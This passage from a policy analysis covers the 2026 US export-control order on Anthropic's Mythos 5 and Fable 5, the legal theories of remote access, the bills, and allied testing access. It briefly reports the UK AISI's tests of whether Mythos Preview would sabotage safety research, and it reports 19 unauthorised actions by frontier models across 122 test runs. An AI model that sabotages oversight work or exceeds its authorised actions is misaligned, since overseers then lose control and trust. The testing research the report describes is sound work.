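Lutnick named the risk of diversion in the letter, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thought public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis.

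Section 4817 suits a worldwide control better because it has no list of countries. One example it gives of an interim control is informing a person that an export needs a licence. But it covers technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational, and the statute requires that process to involve several departments and the public. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

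According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He may have meant that § 744.22 doesn't require one, which seems right. But if Commerce relies on that section, it has to defend a worldwide ban mainly with a rule about a handful of countries.

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could act in a more orderly way in future by using 0Y521, the control list's temporary category for new items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer could see whether its models crossed them. That would fix the secrecy, but BIS would still have to say what counts as exporting a model that stays on its developer's servers.

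### What the export might be

In the letter, Commerce listed the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as the controlled items and required a licence for "sending or taking" them abroad or for their "release" to a foreign national. Anthropic doesn't send the model anywhere when someone uses Claude, so Commerce has to identify something that the user receives in order to call remote use an export.

#### The weights

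Model weights are the easiest to classify as an export, since BIS treated some models' weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. If Anthropic sent its weights to a laboratory in Paris, few lawyers would doubt that this was an export. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees Rozenshtein worried about.

It is unclear whether the deemed-export rule covers even employees' access to weights, because the rule excludes object code. Weights are a bit like object code, since people can't read them and a computer needs them to run the model. If weights count as object code, Anthropic could give them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco without making a deemed export, although it could not send them to Paris as freely. According to the Harvard Law Review, however, access to the weights is probably a release of technology,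 which would put that engineer under the rule.

Calling the models technology also raises a problem, because ECRA defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else, and Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not say what the models were necessary for. The EAR's definition does contain the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, before frontier AI models existed.

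The export rules also exclude published software. The Harvard Law Review calls this "a plausible out" for Anthropic, because so many people could use Fable 5. The exclusion fits open-weight models much better, because Fable 5's customers got a service and no copy of the model. But Commerce would have difficulty raising that objection, because it claimed that giving someone access releases the model to them. By that reasoning, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to anyone who signed up, which starts to look like publication. Restrictions in the customers' contracts would count against the publication argument, which also would not help with Mythos 5, since only vetted partners could use it.

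#### The answers

Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answer might be technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. For example, the control list covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build such software, the user would clearly have received the explanation, and it might need a licence.

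This would also fit a narrower reading of the letter that Mayer Brown considers possible. In that reading, BIS was concerned about what these models could produce for attackers and did not claim power over AI models in general.

Commerce restricted every answer, even though most have nothing to do with a controlled item and many answers about security repeat published information, which the export rules exclude. The Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce identified no particular outputs in the letter, and that future answers did not yet exist when Lutnick signed it. BIS has said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Commerce would therefore have to justify the ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's classifiers could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about that in June.

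The theory also has a consequence that neither side may want. If a dangerous answer is an export of controlled technology, the developer may already need a licence to give it to some foreigners, even without a letter. Every American AI company would then have to treat its safeguards as part of its export compliance, and an ordinary classifier error could be a violation.

#### Access to the running model

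In the letter, Commerce took the broadest position, that access through an API is itself a release. This makes some sense for security, because a foreign intelligence service that can query a model all day gets much of the benefit of owning it. It can also use distillation to keep some of the model's abilities after the developer closes its account. Anthropic has itself often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek use distillation this way.

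The law is less helpful to Commerce, largely because of BIS's earlier statements. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that a "release" requires the technology to be revealed and that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough. A Fable 5 user doesn't see the weights, the design or the source code even briefly. BIS's opinions that cloud services fall outside the export rules also weaken Commerce's position. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

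The Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with object code, that the possibility of distilling a model should not turn a conversation with it into a release. A company may give object code to a foreigner in the United States without making a deemed export, even though an expert can slowly and imperfectly work backwards from it to something like the source code.

The comparison isn't perfect, because someone copying a model can automate distillation and may end up with a useful model without understanding the original. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so the risk of it could justify limiting bulk use by suspicious accounts but is a weak reason to restrict a person who asks one. Members of Congress have also proposed a response outside export law. In July 2026, two senators and two representatives introduced a bill to let AI companies share more information about distillation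 attacks, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

### A French engineer in Texas

Suppose a French engineer works in Houston on a temporary visa. She asks Fable 5 to look for bugs in her company's billing software, and a server in Virginia sends back a list of them. (If she were a permanent resident, the law would not treat her as a foreign person at all.)

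The weights stayed in Virginia and she saw none of the model's source code, so under BIS's 2016 explanation Anthropic released no part of Fable 5 to her. Anthropic did give her information about billing software, but that information isn't necessary to develop, produce or use anything on the control list, so Anthropic does not appear to have exported anything.

The legal result depends on what she asks. If she asks about the software for a controlled machine tool, the reply might contain controlled technology. Anthropic would then have made a deemed export to France, and whether it needed a licence would depend on how BIS treats that technology for France. If she asks how to build hacking software, the facts would favour Commerce most, but it could still object only to that one reply.

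If she flies home to Lyon and asks about the billing software again, the deemed-export rule no longer applies, because she is outside the United States and the text crosses the border in the ordinary way. She still receives the same list of bugs, but no part of the model.

The letter required a licence in all of these cases. For the billing software, Commerce would have to rely entirely on its claim that using the model releases it.

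### Whether sanctions law would work better

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the sanctions under it and doesn't need to show that anyone exported an item. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so it could forbid a company to sell model access to a sanctioned customer under a much less strained reading of the law than export controls would require.

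However, IEEPA has an exception that ECRA lacks. Under the Berman Amendment, the president can't use IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", which include books, films and news. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this exception when he blocked the first Trump administration's ban on new downloads of TikTok. A chatbot's answer is text, so it has some claim to the same protection. But OFAC applies the exception only to materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. It is unclear how a court would rule.

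The president would also need an emergency that fits the situation. The Harvard Law Review considers an existing order, Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. That order was designed for imports, and under it agencies decide which countries or persons are adversaries. They are unlikely to name France. OFAC has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter either. Sanctions look reasonable for cutting off a particular Chinese company but poorly suited to cutting off all foreigners overnight.

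### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not challenge the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada that makes software for drafting court documents, challenged it on June 23, 2026, in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*).

Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, and asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. The IEEPA arguments are slightly odd because Commerce relied on export law, but they would matter most if the government turned to its emergency powers instead.

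Legion told the court that each day of the ban eroded its "ability to survive" in its field, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Gizmodo noted that the model had been available for little more than three days. Legion may well have lost useful work, but it had presumably operated without Fable 5 until June 9.

ECRA makes such suits hard to win. Congress exempted decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute on judicial review, so it isn't enough to show that Commerce reasoned badly or ignored evidence. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion's best argument is that remote use is not an export, which would mean Commerce had exceeded its powers.

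Commerce lifted the order one week after Legion sued, so the court may find nothing left to decide. By early December, no government answer to the complaint, ruling or dismissal was publicly known, and Kessler's short remark to Congress was the closest thing to a public legal defence. Judges sometimes continue with a case when the defendant has stopped voluntarily and could easily start again, and Commerce has given up none of the power it claimed. Its June 26 letter on Mythos 5, which Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, only granted an exemption from a requirement Commerce still considered valid. But Legion would probably have to show a real prospect of another such order, and none is known to have followed.

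### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House passed a bill that would have given Commerce a much firmer basis for it. The vote on January 12, 2026, was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), adds "remote access" to the activities Commerce can control under ECRA. It defines remote access as network access by a foreign person to an item located elsewhere, if the commerce secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

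The bill's supporters talked mostly about Chinese companies renting chips. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who wrote it, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access". Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it claimed in June. The bill is decent evidence of that, but one chamber's opinion of an older law doesn't bind a court. Gabe Amo, a Democratic supporter of the bill, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, so the government could still argue that it did so implicitly.

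If the bill became law, Commerce could require a licence for the French engineer's question about billing software, because she is a foreign person using a server in another state and the definition doesn't require her to be abroad. One cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill concerned foreign persons "of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text printed with the debate has no such limit. Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under ECRA and make the finding of serious risk, but it would no longer have to show that using the model released anything.

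The bill would not let Commerce keep a model from Americans. In June, however, a ban on foreigners also kept Americans from using a model, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If developers begin to check users' nationality, a future ban on foreigners would affect Americans less, and officials might find it easier to impose.

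The bill gives companies no new way to appeal. They can ask the under secretary who runs BIS to reconsider some decisions, but that is unlikely to help against an order signed by his superior, the commerce secretary. The exemption from ordinary judicial review would also cover remote access. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

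The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in late June the lobbying group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). BIS's November rule on rented chips has since dealt with part of the problem by controlling the chips' owners abroad. The bill would also cover a Chinese company's use of chips inside the United States.

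### Three bills to regulate frontier models directly

Congress could avoid the question of whether remote use is an export by regulating the development and release of models, whoever uses them. By early December 2026 there were three serious proposals to do this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

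Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July with four cosponsors. That version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it harder to predict when the regulator would block a model. Developers would have no standard to show they had met, and the regulator would have to decide in each case how much danger was too much, using reports from independent verification organisations.

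The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, although the White House denies that it approves releases. The government could hold back a model without finding it dangerous, so a slow or understaffed regulator could delay a harmless one. Independent organisations would do the testing under this bill too.

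Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published it as a discussion draft, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

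The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Most of this would take effect after 18 months, but the secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that power is for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". During those 18 months, that wording would be the main limit on what the secretary could do. It might have helped Anthropic in June, because it was reasonable to fear that somebody would extend Amazon's bypass, but that possibility is hard to call an immediate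 danger.

| Bill | Could it block a release? | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Only for foreign users | The secretary finds a possible "serious risk" | Within BIS, with very limited court review |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Yes | Danger, judged without binding federal safety standards | Ordinary court review, unless excluded |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, by withholding approval | Approval before release | Ordinary court review, unless excluded |
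| SAFE AI Act, draft | Yes | Government safety standards, or "serious and immediate danger" | Sponsors promise "due process"; ordinary court review, unless excluded |

Hashim and colleagues describe no special right of appeal in any of the three frontier bills. But a company can ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence unless Congress excludes that review, as it did in ECRA. A developer might therefore be safer under a strict licensing law than under export controls, because the government would have to defend its reasons to a judge. The speed of an appeal would matter as much as the right to one. The June order lasted 18 days, and developers now replace their best models every few months, so an appeal that took a year would be of little use.

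None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. Any that have not become law will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the Remote Access Security Act would then have to pass the House again. Democrats will control the new Congress, but President Trump could still veto any bill it passes.

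## How allied governments and foreign customers were affected

Foreign governments and companies depend heavily on American frontier models but have little say in the US government's decisions about them. Most foreign customers lost access to two models for less than three weeks in June 2026, at the same time as Americans did. Governments and cyber defenders that wanted the models with the strongest hacking abilities often waited much longer. Britain's official testers had examined American models before release since 2024, but in September they learned that the White House wanted American agencies to test them first.

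### Britain's early access and the September request

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading developers voluntarily let it test unreleased models. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart, now CAISI, agreed to share access to models. They then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI. In spring 2026 AISI tested whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step network attack, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

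The UK's AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to vetted partners on September 1. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier.

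On September 24, Politico reported a likely reason: the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

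It is unclear when officials made the request. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that it came in September and prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The model came out on September 1, so the request must have come by that day if it was the reason. Anthropic has not explained its decision. It said in its launch announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the government to add foreign partners, which suggests that officials were involved from the start.

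OpenAI had less opportunity to comply because AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved its next flagship model in late September, and the White House changed its mind before GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. As far as public reports show, Mythos 5.1 was the only model AISI missed.

That still mattered, because AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 later without Anthropic's agreement. A foreign government can buy access to a model on general sale like anyone else, but Anthropic never put Mythos 5.1 on general sale. AISI could use Fable 5.1, the public model released alongside it, but Fable's safeguards would probably have hidden some of the abilities AISI most wanted to measure.

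On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request. Butcher adds that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, which covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that developers can now give AISI early access without trouble from the administration. Reuters got no immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic.

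The companies may still refuse to give AISI early access. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model went on general sale on November 17, so the test doesn't show that AISI got it early. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models. Narayan had defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

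A British law would have limits too. Parliament could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, and most developers would probably accept that to keep their British customers. But such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If the US government barred a developer from sharing a model early, the developer might have to delay or skip its British launch.

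### The case for testing in America first

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Repairs to American software would also give allies some protection, since much of the software in a British hospital or a Japanese bank is American.

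AISI's own test results are also a reason to limit the number of testers. AISI recorded the 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 122 test runs in late July, though eWeek notes that it found no real-world harm from them. No American official is reported to have cited this as a reason for the September request.

These reasons for caution with a new model don't explain why British testers had to wait for American ones to finish. The two countries had tested models together in 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. The NSA's classified knowledge partly makes up for CAISI's lower capacity, but it can't replace a second team looking for different problems.

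Testing in sequence can also leave the second tester with no time. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before its planned launch. If American agencies take two weeks, AISI has 16 days. If they take the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI can start only on launch day, too late to change the model without delaying the launch.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such restrictions. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He wrote that any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". The October reversal is evidence against the strongest version of his view, since British lobbying worked within weeks, but access that depends on lobbying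 is a poor basis for a long-term strategy.

### Which other allies got Mythos-class models

In May, European governments were already seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Many of the 111 organisations the administration had approved by early June were abroad. Few of their names are public, so outsiders can't tell how many were banks, power companies or government agencies.

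The known dates show how much the gap between American and foreign access varied.

| Foreign user | Model | Start of American access | Start of foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos Preview | April | Before release |
| General public | Fable 5 | June 9, then July 1 after the shutdown | Same dates |
| AISI | Mythos 5 | June 9, then June 26 | By July 25 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | June 9, then June 26 | Early September |
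| AISI | Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | None before release; later access not reported |

ENISA got Mythos 5 after months of talks, about three months later than the first American partners. By then those partners could use Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still lacked, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. It is unclear who caused the delay, because Anthropic no longer needed a licence but was still consulting American officials about foreign partners.

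Three months is a long time in this field. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the hacking abilities of frontier models, measured by the length of the tasks they could complete reliably, were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, over three months the length of those tasks would grow by a factor of:

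2^(3 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.6

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than this trend, so the true cost of a three-month wait may have been higher.

Foreign defenders had other options. A bank in Frankfurt that couldn't get Mythos 5.1 could apply to Google's Fairwind programme or, from November, buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra. However, models on general sale usually block some legitimate security work. The bank could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

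### The shutdown in June and the reaction abroad

Customers abroad lost and regained Fable 5 on the same days as Americans, but they had more reason to worry while they waited, because Anthropic could have restored the models to Americans alone if it had found a way to check nationality. On June 26, Commerce let only a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

The law firm HSF Kramer noted that the American teams of multinational companies might have tools that they could not share with colleagues abroad. It advised businesses to review their contracts with suppliers and plan for a sudden loss of access. A company can keep a second model ready, but it has to test its software with both, and the second model may also come from an American developer.

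The political reaction was strongest in France. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch", meaning that the US government could turn off Europe's technology at will. Jordan Bardella, of the far-right National Rally, urged support for the French developer Mistral. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." *The Anthropic episode*, by the legal scholar Christakis, collects these and similar remarks from most of the likely candidates for the French presidency. A spokesperson for the European Commission said the order showed again that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but added that measures should not discriminate against partners.

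These were statements, and it is hard to link much spending to the June order because governments and companies were already paying for domestic AI well before it. India approved a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion over five years in 2024. In September 2025 the Dutch chipmaking equipment company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that their government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on domestic models. On April 16, 2026, eight weeks before the shutdown, Britain launched a Sovereign AI Fund for young AI companies, according to Computer Weekly.

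Of these, only the ASML deal was a completed investment in a developer of frontier models. The others were budgets, plans or funds whose investments had not yet been chosen. The June order gave their supporters a strong argument for spending more. But a company that later signed a contract with Mistral or a Chinese supplier may have had other reasons, such as price or a wish to keep its data in its own country.

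Other measures were diplomatic. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security on June 30, the day Commerce lifted the restrictions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. Neither the statement nor the promise gives a country access to any model. In October the British government said it would use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks, which may increase Britain's dependence on the United States because the strongest closed models are American.

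### Whether the order was aimed at allies

Christakis argued that the June order was not a kill switch aimed at Europe. When officials' request for a full withdrawal failed, they needed a legal power they could use the same day, and he thought only export control fitted. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce things.

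The June order applied to foreigners because export law does. Christakis compared it with the controls of the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home. In his view, the order's wording followed from the law and is weak evidence of what officials wanted. The result supports his view, since the models became unavailable in the United States as well as abroad.

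He was still critical of the order. Under its terms, a French engineer who protected a power grid could not use the models, while an American criminal could keep using them. He also quoted a former US official who found it "absurd" that Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China but kept Canadians in the United States from using a leading model. But he thought Europeans who wanted to do without such models altogether were mistaken, because European banks and hospitals need them to find and repair flaws before attackers do.

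Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Washington think tank CEPA, argued that, whatever officials had intended, the United States had shown it could use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, alone and with immediate effect around the world. Allied governments that build their operations on American models therefore take a risk even if Washington means them no harm. For example, a hospital could lose a model during a cyberattack because of an order meant for somebody else.

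The two arguments are mostly compatible, and Christakis himself wrote that the dependence was real, but they lead to different policies. If the June order was a clumsy attempt to deal with a safety problem, allies should ask for notice, shared evidence and a say in decisions. If access has become a means of pressure, promises of these are worth less, and allies have more reason to pay for their own models, even weaker ones.

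Later events make the second reading more plausible than it was in mid-June. Christakis relied on the fact that the shutdown also affected Americans, but the partial return of Mythos 5 and the launch of Mythos 5.1 both favoured them. In September, officials openly gave the developers' nationality as a reason for putting American testers first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, had suggested that the June order might be only the beginning of a broader move to treat AI as a security matter. This evidence suggests that when officials think a model is dangerous, they serve American organisations first and allies when they are ready, though it doesn't show that Washington wanted to hurt its allies.

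### Limits that companies set themselves

Foreign customers can also lose access because of a developer's own policy. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in countries where it doesn't sell its models, such as China. It said Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could distill its models to build competing ones. OpenAI had begun blocking API use from China in July 2024.

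Anthropic's ownership policy has no exception for light use, unlike BIS's rule on rented chips. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore, the start-up can't use Claude even for a few questions a day, although American export law does not generally forbid Anthropic to serve it. The start-up's ownership would not require a supplier to get a licence before renting it a small number of Nvidia chips, though the supplier may still need one because the chips are in Singapore.

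Companies restrict access in friendly countries too. In 2024 Meta refused to license its Llama models that process images to companies based in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. The US government had no known part in that decision. European companies could use other developers' models instead. That would be harder for a Chinese-owned start-up in Singapore, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict Chinese customers. Such a company would probably use an open-weight model or a Chinese service.

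## What the evidence says about rivals, security and markets

A Chinese-owned start-up that can't use Claude still has good alternatives, because the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones. Critics of US export controls cite this gap as proof that the controls have failed to slow Chinese developers. If Chinese models catch up within months, holding back a dangerous American model gives defenders only those months to prepare, and customers who lose access to American models can switch to Chinese ones.

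The gap is fairly easy to measure, but it is much harder to work out how far US policy has changed it. The available studies are less conclusive than people on either side tend to assume.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, about the level of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

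Delaying American releases can also shrink this gap. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 a month later, Kimi's gap at release could have been as short as 34 days without any extra progress in China. The method counts only released models, so American companies may have reached Kimi's level earlier than the dates suggest.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost three months further behind than Kimi. Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells, so access to chips alone doesn't explain who leads in open-weight models. The strongest American developers mostly keep their best models closed.

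The same gap in months can represent different amounts of ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 points between the two groups on Epoch AI's general index from January to May. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

The gap seems somewhat wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Britain's AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model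 almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks, and a model can get stuck there through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

#### Why the tests disagree

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, also examined GLM-5.2 in July 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the newest American models with some safeguards off.

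CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time.

The individual scores show how much the choice of test matters.

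| CAISI test | Available to developers? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Exploiting known software flaws (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

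The maths test can hardly separate these models because they all get nearly everything right. Difficulty explains part of the pattern, but familiarity may too, since developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

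| Measurement | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, general ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

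Three to seven months is a fair summary of the open-weight lag in 2026. Citing only the 64-day figure means choosing the moment most favourable to open-weight models.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

This gap alone can't show how much effect the controls had, because that depends on how large the gap would have been without them. With unlimited Nvidia chips, Moonshot might have matched Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, which would mean the controls delayed it by 64 days. It might also have beaten Fable 5.1, or still have been 64 days behind because it lacked data or experience.

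The gap's history is also inconclusive. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at a steady 6 to 18 months and describes this stability as remarkable given how little money open-weight developers have. A stable gap could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they offset gains Chinese developers would otherwise have made as their budgets and experience grew.

#### Computing power

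The controls are meant to limit computing power, so their effect should show there first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists large AI computing clusters around the world. In early 2025, about 75% of the computing power on the list was in the United States and 15% was in China.

The list covers only 10% to 20% of China's computing power, which leaves a lot of room for error. The true ratio would be 2.5 to 1 if the list captured 20% of American computing power and 10% of China's, and 10 to 1 if those shares were reversed. Counting by location also assigns to Malaysia the chips that a Chinese company rents there. The figures predate the chip sales and the rental rule of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the present balance.

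Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder complained about the chip ban in 2024, and in December 2025 the company wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to win support from Beijing or sympathy from investors, but DeepSeek's admission is fairly credible because a company gains little from telling customers that its model is worse than a competitor's.

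A chip shortage can also do harm that the gap in model performance doesn't show. A company with few chips may still train one excellent model, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer people, which tests of the finished model don't measure.

#### Studies of the controls' effects

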